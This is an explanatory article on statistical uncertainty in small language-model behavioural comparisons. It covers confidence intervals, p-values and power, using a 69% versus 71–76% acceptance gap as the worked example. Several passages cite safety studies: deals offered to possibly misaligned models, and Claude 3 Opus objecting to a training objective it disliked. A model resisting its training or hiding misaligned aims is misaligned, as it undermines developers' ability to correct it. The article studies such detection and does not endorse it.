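# Measurement noise and uncertainty intervals in small behavioural comparisons of language models: the example of a 69% versus 71–76% acceptance gap

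## What a 69% acceptance rate measures

Researchers who study how language models behave often offer a model something, or ask something of it, and count how often it says yes. The share of yes answers is the acceptance rate. Comparing acceptance rates between models, or between two versions of the same offer, is among the cheapest experiments in the field because it needs only a prompt, a small computing budget and a way to tell a yes from a no. The resulting percentages are often close together.

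The example in this section is a summary of a common kind, which reports that one group accepts 69% of the time and the other groups accept 71–76% of the time. It includes no intervals, second run, cell sizes, author or model names, and its figures do not come from any of the experiments described below. A trial is one response from a model to one prompt, scored as acceptance or not. A cell is all the trials of one model under one condition, and the cell size is the number of those trials. The word "group" is also vague, since it could mean a model, a family of models or a version of the prompt.

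Whether the 69% rate is evidence that this group was a little more reluctant or suspicious than the rest depends almost entirely on facts missing from the summary. The calculations in this section assume four cells of 100 independent trials each, with 69, 71, 74 and 76 acceptances. Only the 69, 71 and 76 come from the summary; the number of cells, the 74 and the 100 are assumptions.

### Why anyone counts acceptances

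Some of these experiments bear on safety. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it may have reason to hide this. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal to offer such a model money, computing time or something else it might want in exchange for honest work or evidence of its own misalignment. Alexa Pan, who studies these deals at Redwood Research, told the magazine that the proposal does not depend on whether models have inner experiences, so long as they respond to the incentives. On her view, the relevant evidence is behaviour, and an acceptance rate is the obvious way to measure it.

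Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, tested a version of this on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. The prompt told the model that it was being trained to help with every request, including harmful ones, which conflicted with its existing preferences. When Greenblatt added text allowing the model to object, it objected 85% of the time. Without the conflicting training objective in the prompt, it objected about 0.5% of the time. Greenblatt concluded that the objection rate could reveal the misalignment in this setup.

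A developer could act on a contrast like that, perhaps by adopting the offer as a detection tool or holding back a model that objects too often. Telling 85% from 0.5% takes little statistics. But developers also have to choose between wordings and between models whose rates lie a few points apart, and there, reading percentages at face value can mislead them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) starts from the hope that models will be able to trust companies' honest offers. Someone with that concern could easily take 69% against 76% as a sign that one model trusts offers less, and spend months on a difference that chance produced.

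### How the percentage comes about

An acceptance rate is the number of acceptances divided by the number of scored trials. To run the trials, researchers first write items, which are distinct scenarios or questions. They turn each item into one or more prompts, with instructions about the form of the answer, and then sample responses. A language model builds its text piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same prompt can produce a yes on one run and a no on the next. A person or an automated grader then scores each response.

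Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, took this approach with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. They tested six models on every combination of four sums, from $10 to $10,000, and four pairings of human and AI players, which makes sixteen combinations per model. For each combination they drew 50 responses, resetting the model's context every time so that no response could influence another. They had started with 100 but reduced the number to 50 because the responses varied so little. That reduction is sensible when a model nearly always proposes the same split, but it would be a poor choice for a yes-or-no answer that comes out yes 70% of the time, because single responses then vary almost as much as yes-or-no answers can.

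The cells were apparently not the same size for every model. Sixteen combinations with 50 responses each would give 800 responses per model, but the tables for the proposing role list 779 usable responses for GPT-5 mini and 1,600 for Gemma. Gemma's total fits 100 responses per combination.

The acceptance rate also depends on which responses count as usable. Araujo and Uhlig discarded incomplete and inconsistent responses, such as those in which the two shares did not add up to the total. This is ordinary practice, but it changes the denominator. Suppose a model gives 69 acceptances, 25 refusals and 6 garbled replies in 100 attempts. The rate is 69% if the garbled replies count as non-acceptances, but dropping them gives 69 out of 94, or 73%, which is within the 71–76% range of the other groups.

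Scoring can have a similar effect. Finlinson and West (2025), in *Making deals with AIs*, offered fourteen models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment and asked each for a structured answer with a true-or-false field. A program can read such a field without error, but it is less clear what the models meant by their answers. Gemini-2.0-flash counted as a yes because it reported that users could prompt it to produce biased content. Claude Opus 4 also mentioned possible biases and mistakes, but called them imperfections and answered no. Finlinson and West suspected that the companies' training materials might define misalignment differently. If so, part of the difference in yes answers comes from how the models use the word.

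### The observed rate and the rate behind it

The 69% is the acceptance rate observed in the trials that were run. The quantity of interest is the rate the model would show if the trials continued without limit. The two rates are rarely equal, and they can differ widely when there are few trials.

Finlinson and West took five samples per model, and Gemini-2.0-flash reported misalignment in one of them (20%). In *Xodarap's Shortform*, Xodarap wrote that the same model reported none in a later round, and added, "I'm not sure why." The difference may be due to chance. A model that reports misalignment exactly 20% of the time will report none in about a third of sets of five samples (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

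If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads will typically miss 50 by about five. If two people each toss it 100 times, their counts will differ by five or more slightly over half the time. If four people each toss a weighted coin 100 times, and the coin has a 73% chance of landing heads, their highest and lowest counts will differ by about nine on average. In roughly seven attempts out of ten, they will differ by at least seven, which is the gap between 69 and 76. Four groups with no difference between them would therefore often look like the example, provided that each cell really held 100 independent trials, as assumed here.

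So far the items have stayed fixed. But researchers who study bargaining or deals usually use their thirty scenarios to represent a wider class of situations. The 69% is then also an estimate of the acceptance rate across that whole class. If the thirty scenarios are unusual, even unlimited trials on them would not give that rate.

The mix of items can strongly affect an acceptance rate. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes games in which one language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played three representatives. One requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted, with a single no sending every group back to a fallback payoff. When the proposer could see how many groups gained under each plan, agreements rose from 6 of 60 games (10%) to 31 of 60 (52%). The voters never saw those counts, and they responded to each kind of offer as before.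 They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and on each of the 83 offers that would have cost one group points, that group's representative voted no. The acceptance rate rose because more of the offers helped everyone, but anyone who saw only the two percentages might have concluded that the voters had become more agreeable.

### Standard error, interval, p-value, significance

Four terms describe how far chance may have moved a result.

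The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value because of random sampling. For 69 acceptances in 100 independent trials, it is about 4.6 percentage points. It does not account for scoring mistakes or a biased choice of items.

Readers often confuse the standard error with the standard deviation, which measures how much single trials differ from one another. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports Ultimatum Game acceptance rates for prompts in different languages, including 68.89% ± 46.29% for Punjabi and 75.28% ± 43.14% for Gujarati. The table labels the ± values as standard deviations, but a reader who mistook them for margins of error would think the study very imprecise. For yes-or-no results, the standard deviation depends only on the rate (for Punjabi, √(0.6889 × 0.3111) = 0.4629), so it adds no information about precision. Precision also depends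 on the number of games, and the printed percentages fit 360 per language (248 of 360 is 68.89%). With 360 independent games, the standard error for Punjabi would be about 2.4 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For 69 acceptances in 100, one of the formulas in the next section gives an interval of about 59% to 77%. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many studies. It is not the probability that the true rate lies inside this particular interval, which either contains the true rate or doesn't.

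The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. For 69 against 76 acceptances, with 100 trials in each cell, the usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.27. This is not the probability that the true rates are equal, which would also depend on how plausible a real difference was before the experiment.

Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a threshold set beforehand, usually 0.05. A significant gap may still be small or unimportant, and a non-significant gap does not show that two rates are the same. The gap between 69% and 76% is not significant with 100 trials per cell but would be with 1,000, which is the main reason the bare summary is so hard to use.

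### Facts a reader needs before interpreting the gap

Five facts would turn the example from a set of percentages into something a reader could weigh.

- The cell sizes. A rounded 69% could be 9 acceptances in 13 trials or 690 in 1,000. Ali printed the counts alongside the increase of 41.7 points and its 95% interval of 18.8 to 58.5, so a reader can see at once that the data leave the size of the effect quite uncertain and its direction hardly at all.

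- The number of distinct items. Finlinson and West used one prompt for all fourteen models. That makes the models easy to compare on that prompt, and leaves open how any of them would answer a differently worded offer. In Greenblatt's experiment the wording mattered a good deal: over sixteen versions of the text that let Claude object, the objection rate in the setting described above ranged from 60% to 94%.

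- The samples per item. A cell of 100 trials may hold 100 items sampled once each or five items sampled twenty times each. The second design is much weaker evidence about situations outside the five, even though the cell size is the same.

- The scoring method. A reader needs to know whether a fixed field, a human or another language model decided what counted as a yes, and what happened to replies that were neither yes nor no. A judge that makes mistakes can shift a rate by several points, and further trials will not average such a shift away.

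- The number of comparisons. Four groups already allow six pairwise gaps, and Greenblatt's sixteen wordings allow 120. The largest of many gaps will usually look impressive even if nothing lies behind it. Summaries also tend to drop the context that would let a reader count: Transformer's article compressed Greenblatt's results into the statement that Claude took the deal "over 75% of the time", with no mention of how many versions of the offer there had been. For the 69% group, a reader would want to know whether the researchers had singled it out before the experiment or noticed it afterwards.

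## Intervals for one rate and for the gap between two

The 69% group's standard error of 4.6 points and its interval of about 59% to 77% are calculated the same way as for a series of coin tosses. The same method gives the uncertainty of the gap between two rates, which is larger than the uncertainty of either rate. Many charts show an interval around each rate but none around the gap, and readers who judge the gap by eye often get it wrong.

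### The standard error of a rate

Score each trial 1 for an acceptance and 0 for anything else, and let p be the true acceptance rate, so that the average score is p. An acceptance lies 1 − p above that average and occurs with probability p. A non-acceptance lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

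The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of acceptances in n trials has variance np(1 − p). The acceptance rate is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n, whose square root is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The true rate p is unknown, so researchers usually substitute the observed rate. For 69 acceptances in 100 trials, the standard error is √(0.69 × 0.31/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. With the same number of trials, the standard error varies little in the middle of the scale (5.0 points at a rate of 50%, 4.3 at 76%) but shrinks more towards the ends (2.2 at 95%). Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials, because n is under the square root.

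The derivation is valid only if the trials are independent, and trials that share a prompt often aren't. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that accounted for shared prompts and games were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the simple ones. The calculations below still assume independence.

### Four intervals for one rate

According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows roughly a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, even when the single results are only zeros and ones. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time. This gives the textbook interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval. With p̂ for the observed rate, it is

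p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 69 in 100 it runs from 59.9% to 78.1%.

The formula takes a shortcut. The standard error depends on the true rate, but the Wald interval uses the standard error at the observed rate. Edwin Wilson published an interval without this shortcut in 1927. It contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error worked out at p itself. Writing z for 1.96, the condition is (p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n. This is a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

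[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 69 in 100, the limits are 59.4% and 77.2%. At a true rate of 59.4%, the standard error is 4.9 points, and 1.96 standard errors are 9.6 points, which is the distance up to 69%. At 77.2%, the standard error is only 4.2 points, and 1.96 standard errors are 8.2 points, which is the distance down to 69%. The interval therefore extends further below 69%, towards 50%, than above it.

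Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the shift in the Wilson interval's centre as a weighted average. The centre is the acceptance rate after adding about four trials to the data, half of them acceptances. The Agresti-Coull interval is nearly the same, and is calculated by adding two acceptances and two refusals and then applying the Wald formula. For 69 acceptances in 100 trials, the two intervals agree to about a tenth of a percentage point.

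The exact interval, also known as Clopper-Pearson, does not use the normal distribution. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 69 or more acceptances in 100 would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 69 or fewer would. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The interval is wider as a result, and for most true rates it contains the rate more often than the required 95%.

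A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates before anyone looks at the data. Under the simplest prior, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. In the beta-binomial model, 69 acceptances and 31 non-acceptances update this prior to a beta distribution with parameters 1 + 69 = 70 and 1 + 31 = 32. The range that holds the middle 95% of that distribution is called a credible interval. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate lies in this interval with 95% probability, which can't be said of a confidence interval.

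| Acceptances | Wald | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 13 | 44–94% | 42–87% | 39–91% | 42–87% |
| 69 of 100 | 60–78% | 59–77% | 59–78% | 59–77% |
| 690 of 1,000 | 66–72% | 66–72% | 66–72% | 66–72% |
| 30 of 30 | 100–100% | 89–100% | 88–100% | 89–100% |

For 69 acceptances out of 100, the choice of method moves each limit by about one percentage point, which makes no difference in the example. The methods differ more when there are few observations or the rate is close to 0 or 100%. In Anglin's illustration, an observed rate of 88% from 300 observations has a Wald interval of 84.3% to 91.7% and a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30 observations, the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

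The case in the last row of the table occurs in *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which compares how Claude, Gemini and GPT models intervene to protect someone. The study has 30 responses per cell, and in several cells all 30 showed the behaviour in question. The Wald interval for these cells has zero width, which wrongly implies that 30 responses leave no uncertainty about the rate. The appendix gives Wilson intervals instead, with a lower limit of 88.6% for these cells. According to the appendix, these intervals cover only sampling within a cell, since the whole study used a single scenario.

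### The interval for a gap

Subtracting one rate from another does not subtract their errors. The cells are independent, so an accidental excess in one is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it, and the variances add:

standard error of the gap = √(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂).

With 76 and 69 acceptances in cells of 100, the standard error of the gap is √(0.001824 + 0.002139), or 6.3 percentage points. This is larger than either rate's own standard error (4.3 and 4.6 points) but smaller than their sum. The 95% interval for the gap is 7 ± 12.3 points, or about −5 to +19. The data are therefore compatible with the 69% group accepting anywhere from nineteen points less often than the 76% group to five points more often. Between the 69% and 71% groups, the gap is 2 points and the interval is about −11 to +15.

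The p-value comes from almost the same calculation. If the true rates are equal, the best estimate of the common rate is 145 acceptances in 200 trials, or 72.5%, which again gives the gap a standard error of 6.3 points. The observed gap is 1.11 standard errors. A normally distributed quantity falls at least that far from its mean, in either direction, about 27% of the time, so the p-value is 0.27.

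Robert Newcombe's 1998 interval extends Wilson's improvement to the gap between two rates. Its lower limit uses the distance from 76% down to its lower Wilson limit (9.2 points) and the distance from 69% up to its upper Wilson limit (8.2 points), which combine as √(9.2² + 8.2²) = 12.4. Subtracting 12.4 from the 7-point gap gives −5.4. The distances to the other two Wilson limits combine to 12.1, which gives an upper limit of +19.1. The simple formula gave −5.3 to +19.3.

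Fisher's exact test uses counting instead of the normal approximation. It holds the total of 145 acceptances fixed and calculates how often dividing them at random between two cells of 100 would produce a split at least as uneven as 76 and 69. The resulting p-value is about 0.34. Fisher's test is conservative by design, so its p-value is expected to be higher than the 0.27 from the normal approximation, and both are well above 0.05.

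The choice of test can change the conclusion when a p-value is close to the significance threshold. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), four tests agreed on six of seven close pairs of models. On the seventh, an approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and an exact test gave 0.054, so the same responses showed a significant difference at the 0.05 level with the approximate test but not with the exact one.

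The Bayesian version takes a few lines of code, which draw many rates from each group's beta distribution, subtract them in pairs, and take the middle 95% of the differences. This again gives about −5 to +19. The 76% group has the higher rate in about 86% of the draws.

The 86% probability is nearly the same evidence as the p-value of 0.27, though it looks more persuasive. The remaining 14% is close to the one-sided p-value, which is half of 0.27. The 86% also depends on a prior that treats the two rates as independent. Someone who expected similar models to behave similarly would put more prior weight on small gaps and end with a probability closer to 50%.

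### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the question

Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is no substitute for calculating the interval for the gap. The table below keeps the rates at 69% and 76%, changes only the cell size, and uses the simple formulas throughout.

| Trials per cell | Interval for 69% | Interval for 76% | Interval for the gap, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
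| 100 | 59.9–78.1% | 67.6–84.4% | −5.3 to +19.3 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 62.6–75.4% | 70.1–81.9% | −1.7 to +15.7 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 64.5–73.5% | 71.8–80.2% | +0.8 to +13.2 | 0.03 |

With 400 trials per cell, the 95% intervals for acceptance rates of 69% and 76% overlap between 71.8% and 73.5%, but the interval for the gap between the rates excludes zero, so the gap is significant. Wilson intervals for the two rates also overlap.

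The overlap check is stricter than a significance test because it adds the two standard errors directly. The intervals are separate only if the gap exceeds 1.96 times the *sum* of the standard errors. A significant result requires a gap of only 1.96 times the square root of the sum of their squares, which is always smaller. If both standard errors equal s, the overlap check requires a gap of 3.92s and the significance test 2.77s. The overlap check in effect allows for both rates being off by their full margins in opposite directions, which would take two unlikely errors at once.

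*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rule for reading charts of independent means. If two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01. They can overlap by about half an arm, the distance from the estimate to one end of its interval, before the p-value reaches 0.05. In the last row of the table, the overlap is 1.7 points and the arms are a little over 4, so the rule correctly gives a p-value below 0.05. In the first row, the overlap is longer than a whole arm, so the rule gives a p-value above 0.05.

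Clearly separated intervals are therefore good evidence that two independent cells differ, but overlapping intervals don't show whether they do. *ActReview* (2026), a study of automatically generated peer reviews, avoids strong claims from small differences whose intervals overlap. This rule reduces false claims but misses some real differences. It can miss many of them when the systems answer the same items, because a paired comparison is often much more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

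The opposite shortcut, checking whether one rate's interval excludes the other rate, is riskier. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models with at most 65 responses per cell, uses it in an appendix. It calculates a Wilson interval for an outlying model and calls that model distinguishable from the leading models at the 95% level if the interval's lower limit exceeds their observed rate. This ignores the error in the leading models' rate. The omission has little effect if that rate pools many responses, but a considerable one if the two cells are the same size. At 200 trials per cell, for example, the interval for 69% ends at 75.4% and so excludes 76%, although the p-value for the gap is 0.12.

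### How far the normal approximation falls short in small samples

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out formulas for error bars on language model evaluations, including the simple interval for a rate. The formulas rest on the central limit theorem, which is about large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agreed that evaluations need error bars but argued that these formulas make the bars too short when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. Many current tests are that small. Bowyer and colleagues cited a mathematics competition set with 15 problems and LiveBench, a regularly refreshed benchmark that averages 55 examples per task.

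They measured the problem on simulated data, for which the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), 80,000 in all. They then calculated intervals by every method, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and measured the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contained the true rate. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave nearly identical results.

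With 100 results per dataset, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower still for smaller datasets. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates, also produced intervals that covered the true rate too rarely. Wilson and beta-binomial intervals stayed close to the stated level at every dataset size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these and consider the exact interval needlessly wide.

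The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, and the shortfall varies widely with the true rate. By direct calculation from the binomial distribution, the Wald interval's coverage with 100 trials is about 88% when the true rate is 95%, but almost the nominal 95% when the true rate is 69%. The warning therefore matters little for acceptance rates around 70% in cells of 100, but a great deal for behaviours that are nearly universal or very rare, such as objecting in Greenblatt's control condition, where the rate was about 0.5%.

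Bowyer and colleagues also found that, for the gap between two independent models, the simple interval again contained the true value less often than it should in small samples. They regard Newcombe's interval as better but harder to implement, and an interval derived from Fisher's test was too wide. Bayesian intervals did well both for the gap and for the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in the two groups. When questions came in clusters, or both models answered the same questions, Bayesian models built for that structure did best. The same pattern held for the F1 score, a measure of classifier accuracy that isn't a simple average.

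The main simulations favour the Bayesian methods because they draw the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian intervals assume, which guarantees that a credible interval has the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with fixed rates. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide on small datasets, but less so as the datasets grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the simple intervals. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so the match cannot explain its good results.

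They also addressed the objection that the central limit theorem works well enough when its assumptions hold. They replied that the alternatives are as easy to use, do no worse in large samples, and spare researchers from guessing how large a sample is large enough. They chose a deliberately vague title because no single cut-off exists. Computing time is not an obstacle either, since their slowest calculation took 200 milliseconds.

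Later simulations support the main argument but correct part of it. Anglin tested intervals for text classifiers with samples of 10 to 250 and also found that the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate and advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

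But when two models answer the same yes-or-no items, Arawjo found that an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and ran much faster. The Bayesian method got worse beyond about 125 items, which contradicts the claim that the alternatives do no worse in large samples. A likely cause is that it draws 10,000 candidate answers from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer candidates fit at all as the data grow.

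The Bonett-Price interval is an adjusted Wald interval, and Wilson's derivation also starts from a normal approximation, so the title of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* is stronger than the evidence supports. The problems come from using the approximation without a correction, and the corrections are simple.

### Four Claude models between 69% and 71.5%

A published comparison has figures much like the example's. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games from economics and game theory. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The larger Claude models played against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move.

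| Model | Trials | Mean cooperation | 95% interval | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 72 | 71.5% | 63.8–79.3% | 33.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 70.9% | 63.7–78.0% | 34.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 71 | 70.4% | 62.3–78.6% | 35.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 69.0% | 62.4–75.5% | 31.1 |

Each percentage is the mean score across trials. One trial is a game of several rounds, and its score is the fraction of rounds in which the model cooperated. Because a score can fall between 0 and 1, the formula for yes-or-no results, √(p(1 − p)/n), doesn't apply. The standard error is instead the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, which for Sonnet 4.5 is 31.1/√87, or 3.3 points.

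Affonso describes the intervals as Wilson intervals, but the printed limits match the mean plus or minus 1.96 times these standard errors. That formula suits graded scores, but anyone who wants to reproduce the numbers needs to know which formula was used. If 60 of 87 yes-or-no trials had been acceptances, also 69%, the Wilson interval would run from about 59% to 78%, wider than the printed 62.4% to 75.5%. Partial scores make a mean more precise for the same number of trials because scores between 0 and 1 vary most when they are all zeros and ones.

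The highest and lowest of the four models differ by 2.5 points. The standard error of that difference is √(3.96² + 3.33²), or 5.2 points, which gives an interval of about −8 to +13 and a p-value of about 0.63. The table ranks the models from Opus 4.6 down to Sonnet 4.5, but the data don't support that order. Affonso doesn't rely on it and describes the four models as a cluster.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the study's larger gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, cooperated 39.8% of the time over 528 trials. That is 29 points below Sonnet 4.5, with an interval of about 22 to 37 points. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative.

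But Haiku also played against other language models, while the four larger models did not. The Claude models cooperate far more after an opponent has cooperated than after a defection, so their opponents affect their scores. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. The models caused part of that difference themselves, because some of the fixed strategies respond to cooperation with cooperation. The rest comes from the choice of opponents, and the interval of 22 to 37 points does not account for it.

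## How cell size decides what can be detected

The gap between 69% and 76% was not significant with 100 or 200 trials per cell, but it was with 400. The table below covers a wider range of cell sizes with the same simple formulas, and adds the gap between 69% and 71%. (Fifty trials can't produce exactly 69% acceptances, so the first row is slightly artificial.)

| Trials per cell | 69% v 76%: interval for the gap, in points | p-value | 69% v 71%: interval for the gap, in points | p-value |
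|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10.4 to +24.4 | 0.43 | −16.0 to +20.0 | 0.83 |
| 100 | −5.3 to +19.3 | 0.27 | −10.7 to +14.7 | 0.76 |
| 300 | −0.1 to +14.1 | 0.055 | −5.3 to +9.3 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | +3.1 to +10.9 | 0.0005 | −2.0 to +6.0 | 0.33 |

The 95% margin of error on the 7-point gap between 69% and 76% is about 17 points with 50 trials per cell, 12 with 100, 7 with 300 and 4 with 1,000. The gap narrowly misses significance at 300 trials per cell and reaches p = 0.05 at about 313. The 2-point gap between 69% and 71% would need about 4,000. With 1,000 trials per cell, the data would clearly show that the 76% group accepts more often, but the true gap could still plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 11 points.

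### Power and the number of trials needed

A new experiment needs more than 313 trials per cell to detect a true gap of 7 points reliably. With 313, it would miss the gap about half the time, because the observed gap falls below 7 points by chance in roughly half of all experiments, and a gap below 7 is not significant at that cell size. The probability that a study of a given size finds a true gap of a given size significant is called its power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which still leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a gap that exists.

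The cell size for 80% power follows from two facts about the normal distribution. An observed gap is significant at the 0.05 level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of experiments to end up past the significance line, the true gap must therefore be 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, or 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

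p₂ − p₁ = 2.8 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of trials per cell:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

If the true rates are 69% and 76%, each cell needs 7.85 × 0.3963/0.0049, or about 635, trials. If they are 69% and 71%, each cell needs about 8,200. An experiment with four groups would therefore need about 2,500 independent responses for the 7-point gap and 33,000 for the 2-point gap. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28, which increases the requirement for the 7-point gap to about 850 trials per cell.

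Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives a slightly more exact formula, which uses the average of the two rates in the 1.96 term because the significance test assumes that the rates are equal. Here, this raises the required cell size only from 635 to 638. The guide checks the formula by simulating 40,000 experiments with true rates of 85% and 87% and the required 4,724 items per model. The simulated power is 80.2%.

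The required sample size is divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed. The number also depends on the baseline rate. In Sabr Research's table, detecting a rise of 2 points takes 8,080 items from a baseline of 70% but only 1,506 from 95%, where single results vary less. Large effects need few items at any baseline. By the same formula, detecting Ali's jump in agreements from 10% to 52% would take fewer than 20 independent games per condition.

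Running the calculation in reverse gives the power of an existing study. If the true rates are 69% and 76%, an experiment with 100 trials per cell has about 20% power, so about four in five such experiments would fail to detect the gap. Power is 12% with 50 trials per cell, 48% with 300 and 94% with 1,000. If the true gap is 2 points, an experiment with 100 trials per cell would show a significant difference about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no gap.

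One can also fix the cell size and calculate the smallest gap that the study would detect with 80% power. For cells of 100 and a first rate of 69%, that gap is an increase of about 16 or 17 points. Sabr Research does this calculation for well-known benchmarks, assuming accuracy near 50%, where the noise is greatest. The smallest detectable gap is 15.2 points for HumanEval (164 programming problems), 8.8 points for SWE-bench Verified (500 software tasks) and 1.7 points for MMLU (14,042 exam questions). Leaderboards often rank models on smaller differences than these.

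The limit is 2.8 standard errors, but an observed gap needs only 1.96 to be significant, so Sabr Research goes too far in treating every reported gap below the limit as noise. On HumanEval, an observed gap of 11 points would be significant, although a study of that size would often miss a true gap of 11 points. The limit is useful for planning a study, but the interval is a better guide to interpreting its results.

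*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a 2020 paper by Card and colleagues, had already made the same complaint about language research. Its example, according to Sabr Research, was a typical machine-translation test of 2,000 sentences, which had only about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a common measure of translation quality.

### What 92 comparisons can show

It is easy to add trials when a model only has to answer a prompt, but harder when a test depends on scarce human judgements. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The paper used only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored with strong confidence and at least two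 points apart on a five-point scale. It also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

The strict selection improved the labels but shrank the sample. Among proposals written for the same prompt, the two-point rule raised agreement with other researchers from 68% to 83% but cut the number of comparisons from about 60 to fewer than 20.

The best of nineteen models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. The Wilson interval runs from about 50% to 69%, and guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance and every other model as within two standard deviations of chance. One pair can move a score across that threshold. If the score were a simple count, 55 correct pairs would give a p-value of 0.06 against guessing, and 56 would give 0.04. If all nineteen models guessed independently, the best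 score would also average about 60%.

The evidence for Fable 5 is better on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, where it scored 69%, which is unlikely from guessing. That implies it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, whose proposals came from the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its prompt on those pairs. But a split like this is more convincing if the researchers chose it before looking at the scores.

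The benchmark is large enough to distinguish Fable 5 from people, but too small to rank most of the models against each other. Baig and colleagues estimated from 85 of the pairs that experienced researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The 17-point gap between that estimate and Fable 5's score has an interval of about 4 to 30 points, assuming the two figures are independent. Two independent scores near 50% on 92 pairs have to differ by about 14 points to be significant, and Baig and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about the models' relative performance.

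By that standard, one claim in the paper is too strong. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, which Baig and colleagues call a clear improvement. If the two samples were independent, the p-value would be about 0.10. A paired comparison might give a lower p-value, since both scores come from the same 92 pairs. The model also improved by 12 points when it rated one proposal at a time, which gives the claim some support, but that test used the same pairs.

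These calculations overstate how much the 92 pairs can show. The pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs, so they contain less information than 92 independent comparisons would. The lowest score that Baig and colleagues report, about 41%, is also compatible with guessing, because even with 92 independent pairs, a score would have to fall below about 40% before guessing became an unlikely explanation.

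### Why significant gaps from small cells are too large

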